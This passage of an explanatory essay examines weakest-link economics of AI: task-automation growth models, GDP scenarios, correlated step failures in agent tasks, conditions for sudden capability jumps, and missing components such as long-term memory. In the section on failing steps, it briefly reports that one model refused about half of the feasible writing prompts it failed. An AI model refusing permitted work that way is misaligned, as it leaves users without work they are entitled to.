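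The 38 low scores don't fit the minimum, which predicts a combined score equal to the weaker one. They fit the product better, but they would also occur if the combined prompts were harder. Zhong and colleagues aimed for the same mix of easy and hard prompts in every set, but it is difficult to judge whether a hard coding prompt is as hard as a hard prompt that needs coding and a web search. The experiment with instructions is better evidence, because it changes a capability and keeps the combined task the same.

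### Links between tasks

A *task* in an economic model is a piece of work such as fitting a windscreen or running a classroom. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat such tasks as the weak links. In their model, people or machines can do each task:

output of task i = machine productivity × capital + human productivity × labour

Machines can fully replace people within a task, and firms switch once machines are cheaper. The tasks combine through the constant-elasticity formula with σ = 0.3, so no amount of one task makes up for another. Automation helps mainly by moving a task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

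To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in *total factor productivity* (output growth beyond what extra capital and labour explain) would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and the results are sensitive to it. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap in productivity growth between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

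They also work out what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP today, their term in the formula drops out and

new GDP / old GDP = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.3, this gives:

| Share of the economy with unlimited output | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.9% higher |
| a third (all cognitive work) | 19% higher |
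| 95% | 3.6 times as high |
| 99% | 7.2 times as high |
| 100% | no limit |

Most of the potential gain comes at the very end. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last weak link will be people checking AI's work, which would hold back growth even if AI did 99% of everything else. Based on the table, a sevenfold increase would still be possible before human checking fully limited growth.

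Weakening one link lowers output much more than strengthening it raises output. In the example with ten inputs at 100, making one of them infinite raises output only to 111, while cutting it to 1 lowers output to 9.2. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that, because of this asymmetry, weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms forward, since someone who used a powerful model to disable one essential system, such as the financial network, could do enormous damage.

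Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. In one, automation continues its historical pattern, and by 2060 incomes are only 13% higher than they would be under constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones gave slightly higher figures from later simulations, with incomes 15% above trend in the slow case and growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast one.

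Weakest-link reasoning does not require an AI model to have separate skills. The simulations assume something close to a perfect general factor. A single stock of ideas drives progress, and as it grows, machine productivity rises by the same percentage in every task. Weak links remain because machines start much further behind at some tasks than at others. A network with one general ability could therefore transform software while a shortage of electricians still limited the economy.

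Overlap could still affect how long the wait lasts. If learning to repair a circuit helps a robot learn to care for a patient, machines might take over the remaining tasks in quick succession. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, makes a version of this argument. It predicts robots that match a typical person at general work by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Some bottlenecks, such as energy, would remain, but most would not involve human labour, so slow human improvement would no longer limit output. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

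The post's main evidence is a trend, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, of models completing longer and longer tasks. Most of METR's tasks are software tasks, so extending the trend to physical work is the weak step. The post also cites progress in robot dexterity and argues that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. If robots arrive on that schedule, the long delay in the slower simulation disappears, whatever the elasticity.

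Another reply concerns where inventors direct their efforts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model's single stock of ideas improves every task alike, although firms have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", a kind of labour that grows with investment in AI. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) analyses a model with some of this behaviour. When tasks are complements, capital flows disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps increasing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. These models show that weak links need not last, but they don't show how soon real firms would remove them.

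### Steps that fail together

How often an AI agent completes a job with several necessary steps depends on both its success rate at each step and whether its failures coincide. Suppose a job has ten necessary steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If failures are independent, it finishes the job on 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its attempts. If they always coincide, so that each attempt fails at every step or at none, it finishes 90% of the time. If every failure falls on a different attempt, it never finishes.

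The benefit of perfecting one step also depends on whether failures overlap. Perfecting one of the ten steps raises the success rate from 35% to 39% if the steps fail independently. If they all fail on the same attempts, perfecting one adds nothing, because the other nine still fail on those attempts.

A general factor does not imply that one model's failures coincide. The factor comes from correlations across models, whereas the success of a job depends on correlations across one model's attempts. If one model gets each of a job's ten steps right 95% of the time and another 80% of the time, their scores on the steps are perfectly correlated across the two models. But if each model's failures are independent, they finish the job only 60% and 11% of the time.

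In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured whether failures on different rules tend to occur in the same response. She gave 15 models writing prompts with one to twelve rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter, and used programs to check each rule. Failures on two rules had an average correlation of only 0.067, calculated within each model so that differences between strong and weak models could not inflate it. The correlation reached about 0.5 for a few pairs of rules that depended on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. With eight rules, the models followed each rule about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time.

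Independence is only a rough approximation here, since it predicts that models would follow all eight rules 0.41^8 of the time, or less than 0.1%. Part of the difference from the observed rate comes from averaging over unequal models. The strongest, GPT-5.5, followed 80% of the rules overall, so it would follow eight independent rules about 17% of the time. Vasileva also took the median correlation across models, which can hide a few models whose failures tend to coincide. GPT-5.2, for instance, refused about half of the feasible prompts it failed, and a refusal breaks most of the rules at once.

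Retrying is different, because its benefit depends on whether failures are independent across attempts. If an agent has an independent 35% chance of completing the ten-step job on each attempt, five attempts give it an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But if it always succeeds on 35% of jobs and always fails on the rest, extra attempts don't help. Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times. Their success rates rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have added 51 to 54. The models wrote different answers each time but often failed again on the same prompts. A model can therefore have a fairly stable weak link on a given prompt, even when its failures on different rules within a response are nearly unrelated.

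### Conditions for a jump

One addition can cause a large jump only if nothing else substitutes for it, it has fallen far behind, the other inputs are already strong, and it arrives quickly. The ten-input example shows how much each condition matters:

| Change to the example | Output before | Output once the weak input reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.2 | 100 |
| inputs substitute easily (elasticity of 2) | 83 | 100 |
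| the weak input starts at 50 | 91 | 100 |
| the other nine inputs are only at 10 | 5.3 | 11 |

If the weak input instead grows over four years, from 1 to 3, 10, 30 and finally 100, output rises from 9.2 to 24, 53, 81 and 100. This progress is very fast, but it is spread across all four years.

Overlap between skills makes it easier to substitute for a weak one. A network with many shared parts may have several routes to the same answer, as self-repair after ablation suggests. Some of those routes may be unreliable, so overlap weakens the condition that a weak skill has no substitute, but doesn't remove it. People and ordinary software can also make up for a weak skill, whether or not the model's skills overlap.

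Overlap most weakens the assumption that one skill can fall far behind the others. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on logic improved maths, and a model that gains from practice in other domains is less likely to stay at 1 in one skill while the rest reach 100. But the same experiments found little transfer to puzzles, so overlap keeps some skills from falling behind more than others.

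Economic pressure also works against long delays. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not jump comparably, because the new guns would cost so much more. AI Impacts notes that this argument is theoretical and that its support in practice is uncertain. The argument also depends on manufacturers knowing which threshold matters and how to reach it.

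General progress can leave gaps in the same places. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on irregularly spaced pillars, with spans of 2 and 8 metres. Doubling the number of pillars shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but someone crossing the bridge still spends 80% of the time on the long ones. In the paper's mathematical model, more training data likewise lowers the average error without changing the relative unevenness. The absolute gaps do shrink, so a user who can't risk a span longer than 5 metres could cross the bridge only after the doubling. Usefulness would jump even though no particular skill had been missing, which is the "payoff threshold" case rather than the "missing gear" case.

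Overlap does little to weaken the condition that the other skills are strong, and may even help them improve together, but it can make them harder to keep strong while the last skill is trained. Suppose that training the weak skill up to 100 lowers the other nine from 100 to 80. If the weak skill started at 1, output still rises from 9.2 to 82. If it started at 50, output falls from 91 to 82. Interference between skills therefore does little to prevent a very large jump in output when one skill is very weak, but it is a serious obstacle to small improvements in an already balanced model.

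Overlap could make progress faster or slower. A model that already has the prerequisites can learn a new skill much faster, as the parity networks did when they learned the 16-bit composite. But if the new skill interferes with old ones, developers have to retrain those too. Deploying a finished skill also takes time. Jones's slides mention self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

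### What an entangled network can still lack

Even if all of a network's skills share parameters, the network may lack something those parameters can't supply, the simplest example being an input channel. Zhong and colleagues compared four language models as graders. On reasoning, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B agreed with human experts about as well as the other models did (a correlation of 0.70), but it had no results for the three sets of prompts with images because it could take in only text. Better reasoning would not have changed that, but a component that turned images into usable input could have let it handle all three sets.

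Working space is another example. Vasileva first limited Claude 4.7 Opus to 4,096 *tokens* (words or word pieces) per response, and it came tenth out of 15 models. It used much of that limit on reasoning before it wrote the answer. With 16,384 tokens and the same parameters, it came second. A higher limit also helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose success rate then fell below 50% at five rules instead of three. Telling the models to plan first made no consistent difference.

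This is close to the jump the missing-piece argument predicts. The models could already do more than their scores suggested, all of their answers needed the same resource, and adding it took no further training. But a user can change a token limit in seconds, so it could hardly hold back the whole industry for long.

Long-term memory is a more important candidate for the weakest link, because developers can't supply it by raising a limit. A network needs either a store outside its weights or a safe way to update those weights, however much its skills overlap. Even a very strong general factor isn't evidence that models have long-term memory, because factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all the models share.

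Adding the store might still not produce a sudden jump. The network has to learn what to save, when to look it up and how much to trust it. In Tsiokos's experiments, connecting two abilities was not always enough to make them work together. If the memory returned the wrong client's instructions on one day in ten, the accountant's assistant would still need supervision. An early version might therefore raise the weak input from 1 to 10, which in the ten-input example takes output only about halfway.
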